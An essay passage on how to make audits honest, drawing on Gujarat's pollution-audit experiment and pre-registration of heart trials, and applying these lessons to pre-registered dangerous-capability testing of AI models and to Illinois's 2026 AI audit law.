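Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

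These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

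- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

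Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

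Auditors under the old system tended to report that plants only just complied. For airborne particles, they put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new terms. The same firms behaved differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the new system did not simply replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

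About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit was 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

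The severity of the regulator's penalties probably explains why only the dirtiest plants improved when reports became more honest. When a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, more than 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so its timing provides some weaker evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began, while reports under the old system showed no jump. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, though anything else that changed for the same auditors that year could have contributed.

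Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and invent the readings. Checks alone are a weak incentive if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. AI companies could easily adopt the fixed fee alone, but Moore and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would not be enough, since agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients.

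A more serious limit is that many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have been making up numbers, which counts as lying in the earlier table. A reform that deters liars may not correct people who believe their own biased estimates. Random assignment should help with both lying and sincere bias, because it leaves the auditor with no client to please. Paying auditors for accuracy would work less well on sincere people, who think they are already accurate.

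The colleges could also measure the same chimney again. A judgment that a model "does not seem close" to replacing a company's researchers can't be checked that directly. But an outside team could repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests with its own elicitation, choosing the tests only after the developer had submitted its results. If the outside team regularly got higher scores, the developer's elicitation was probably too weak.

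### Heart trials before and after registration

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width, but researchers judge the treatment by one main outcome. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever result looks best. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers name their main outcome in advance.

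Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Found a benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
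| Found no significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Found harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall in benefits is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose one of those as the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, close to the earlier 57%.

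This calculation assumes that every research team able to change its main outcome after seeing the data would have done so, which makes registration look like a complete explanation. Kaplan and Irvin do not show that the earlier teams did this. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome, so readers of those papers could not have checked whether it had changed.

### Other explanations for the fall in benefits

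Several rival explanations fit the data poorly. Comparing a treatment with an effective drug is a harder test than comparing it with a placebo, but about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failures can't explain much either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have produced more positive results.

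Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less room to help. Outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. Promising new heart drugs may also have become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because regulators had already approved all the treatments, but an approved drug can still fail when used for a new purpose.

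The later trials also tended to have harder goals, but this explains little of the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit. A rough sorting of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list suggests that 16 of the earlier 30 relied on measurements such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with only 4 of the later 25. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths. But among the remaining trials, which counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

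The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, and at least 12 of the later trials had begun before the 1997 law, so their researchers must have registered partway through. Registering then could still have constrained them if they had not yet seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before enrolling the first patient.

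Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would have been better, and random assignment better still. In Gujarat, both systems operated in the same seasons, so a change in the weather or the economy would have affected both groups of plants. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim registration caused the fall. It probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

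### Why it helps to write the criterion first

The logic of registration is stronger than this evidence for it. Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that each outcome has a chance q of showing a benefit by luck. If researchers measure m unrelated outcomes and may choose among them afterwards:

chance that at least one shows a benefit = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Under the usual statistical standard, a useless treatment has a probability q of about 2.5% of looking beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers can choose among m = 20 outcomes, the probability that at least one looks beneficial is about 40%, even if nobody falsifies anything. Naming one outcome beforehand reduces m to 1 and the probability to about 2.5%.

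The same formula applies to AI tests, with "below threshold" as the wanted result. Suppose a model is above the threshold and its developer could reasonably rely on any of five tests, each with a 20% chance of wrongly placing the model below it. If the developer picks one test in advance, the chance of a false "below threshold" result is 20%. If the developer runs all five and then decides which was the most realistic, there is a 67% chance that at least one gives that result. People who sincerely ask which test is best will find it easier to think of reasons for choosing the one that gave the result they wanted.

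People who write down a criterion before the results are in don't know which choice will favour the verdict they want, so a written criterion can work against motivated reasoning as well as lying. In Kunda's terms, they have chosen the rule of inference before their wishes can bias the choice.

Unlike a careless drug trial, which tends to disappoint the researchers who ran it, a hurried test for dangerous AI abilities favours the verdict the developer wants. The developer therefore has to register a minimum amount of elicitation as well as a test and a score.

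### A record made before testing

The following record is for an invented company that wants to know whether its next model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company writes the record before the first test and before anyone sets a launch date. As in the earlier examples, the company treats a model as above the threshold if the probability exceeds 10%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
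| Starting estimate | 15%, with the reasons for it |
| Criterion | How many of 20 unpublished research tasks, each about a week long, the model completes. Junior researchers completed about half in a trial run. Outside markers do not know whether a person or the model did the work. |
| Result that counts as "above" | 8 or more tasks |
| Result that counts as "below" | 3 or fewer tasks |
| Anything in between | Treat the model as above until a second test, with rules also written in advance |
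| Minimum effort | Six weeks, the best available scaffold and three attempts at each task. If testing stops early, a low score does not count. |
| Staff survey | Thirty randomly chosen users of the model each write down a probability. A median over 10% also counts as "above". |
| Follow-up | An interviewer who has not seen the answers asks all 30 the same questions. Any search for marking errors covers failed tasks as well as completed ones. The company reports the results before and after correction. |
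| Who decides | Three people with no responsibility for the launch, one of them from outside the company. Each writes a verdict and reasons before they confer. The chief executive can overrule them only in writing. |
| Changes | The company dates and explains each change, and also reports the verdict under the original rule. |

The company can check in advance whether these numbers could support a finding. Suppose a model at the threshold has a 40% chance of completing each task, and a model well below it has a 10% chance. The stronger model would complete three or fewer tasks about 1.6% of the time, and the weaker one about 87% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a result of three or fewer lowers the estimated probability that the model is at the threshold from 15% to about 0.3%, which would justify a finding of "below". This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. Real tasks would probably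 overlap, so the result would be somewhat weaker evidence.

The equal follow-up avoids the one-sided checking in Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6. If the invented company's model completes nine tasks and someone finds a marker was too lenient on two of them, the company may correct the mistake. But it must also look for markers who were too strict, and readers can still see the original count of nine.

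The deciders may still conclude that the test was flawed and depart from the rule, sometimes rightly, but the record will show the departure. Investigators had no such record when they tried to explain the credit rating agencies' adjustments.

### What a record cannot fix

A written rule is little help once the test is saturated. A company could commit in the record to treating a saturated test as "above" until a better one exists, but that wouldn't produce a better test. A company that expects following the rule to be expensive may prefer to drop it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

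A company can also commit itself to the wrong criterion. SANDS, one of the two later heart trials that found a benefit, had registered the thickness of an artery wall as its measure of success. The treatment group did not have fewer deaths or heart problems, and it had more adverse events. Patients would have cared more about these outcomes than about artery thickness. Similarly, a test made up of 20 well-defined research tasks may miss what makes a researcher useful over a year.

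Motivated reasoning can also affect the criterion itself. Developers test snapshots of a model during training and can often predict its score fairly well, so they may sincerely settle on a passing mark just above the score they expect. Writing the record before training begins would help, as would letting an outsider set the mark. Neither is possible for a danger that nobody has thought of yet. If testers discover one, the company should be free to find the model above the threshold regardless of what is in the record.

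Finally, somebody has to compare the record with the verdict. If only the company can do that, it can also decide that a departure was too minor to mention.

### Who appoints, pays and publishes

Illinois will require an outside check of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it is the first state law to require independent annual audits of large AI developers, which it defines as those with revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

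The table compares its terms with those of the two systems in Gujarat. It draws on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and on the audit clause in the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
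| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the verdict? | In practice, yes | No, only on accuracy | No |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for a random fifth | The audit clause requires nobody to |
| Who sends the regulator the report | The auditor | The auditor | The developer, with redactions |

Illinois's rules on appointing and paying auditors are closer to the system that failed. They forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and they forbid payment that depends on the result. But the developer hires an auditor every year and can replace a strict one without breaking these rules. Unlike Gujarat's old rules, the audit clause doesn't limit how long the same auditor can stay.

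The developer can't suppress the whole report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Under the Senate's text, it may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it can. This is better than the arrangement for METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto. But the developer still makes the redactions, and the reasons for a close threshold decision could easily involve trade secrets or security.

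The audit is also limited to whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, including the duty to follow its own framework. It doesn't cover whether the developer's verdict was right. Almost any verdict complies with a framework that lets executives decide by "holistic judgment". The auditor has something definite to check if the framework requires a record like the one above.

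A separate clause in the Senate's text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The clause would catch many liars, but it would often exempt motivated reasoners, because they act in good faith and the evidence near a threshold often makes either verdict reasonable.

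The penalties are modest too. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. The Gujarat results suggest that penalties this small may not change companies' behavior much, although a bad audit could also drive away an AI developer's customers or lead to stricter laws.

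Illinois might not run the audits itself. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. The act also lets developers comply by meeting equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits.

In September 2026, AI developers pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The same questions about appointment, payment and publication apply to these evaluators and to the White House accord on AI. An evaluator may work inside a company with full access to its models and still depend on that company for next year's work.

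Illinois already has part of what it would need to copy Gujarat's new system, because the act lets the emergency agency charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend that fee to cover the audits, let the agency assign auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. Finding the auditors would be the hard part. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing a standard job, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and some of those have ties to the developers. An AI auditor would also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, which would save effort but give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.
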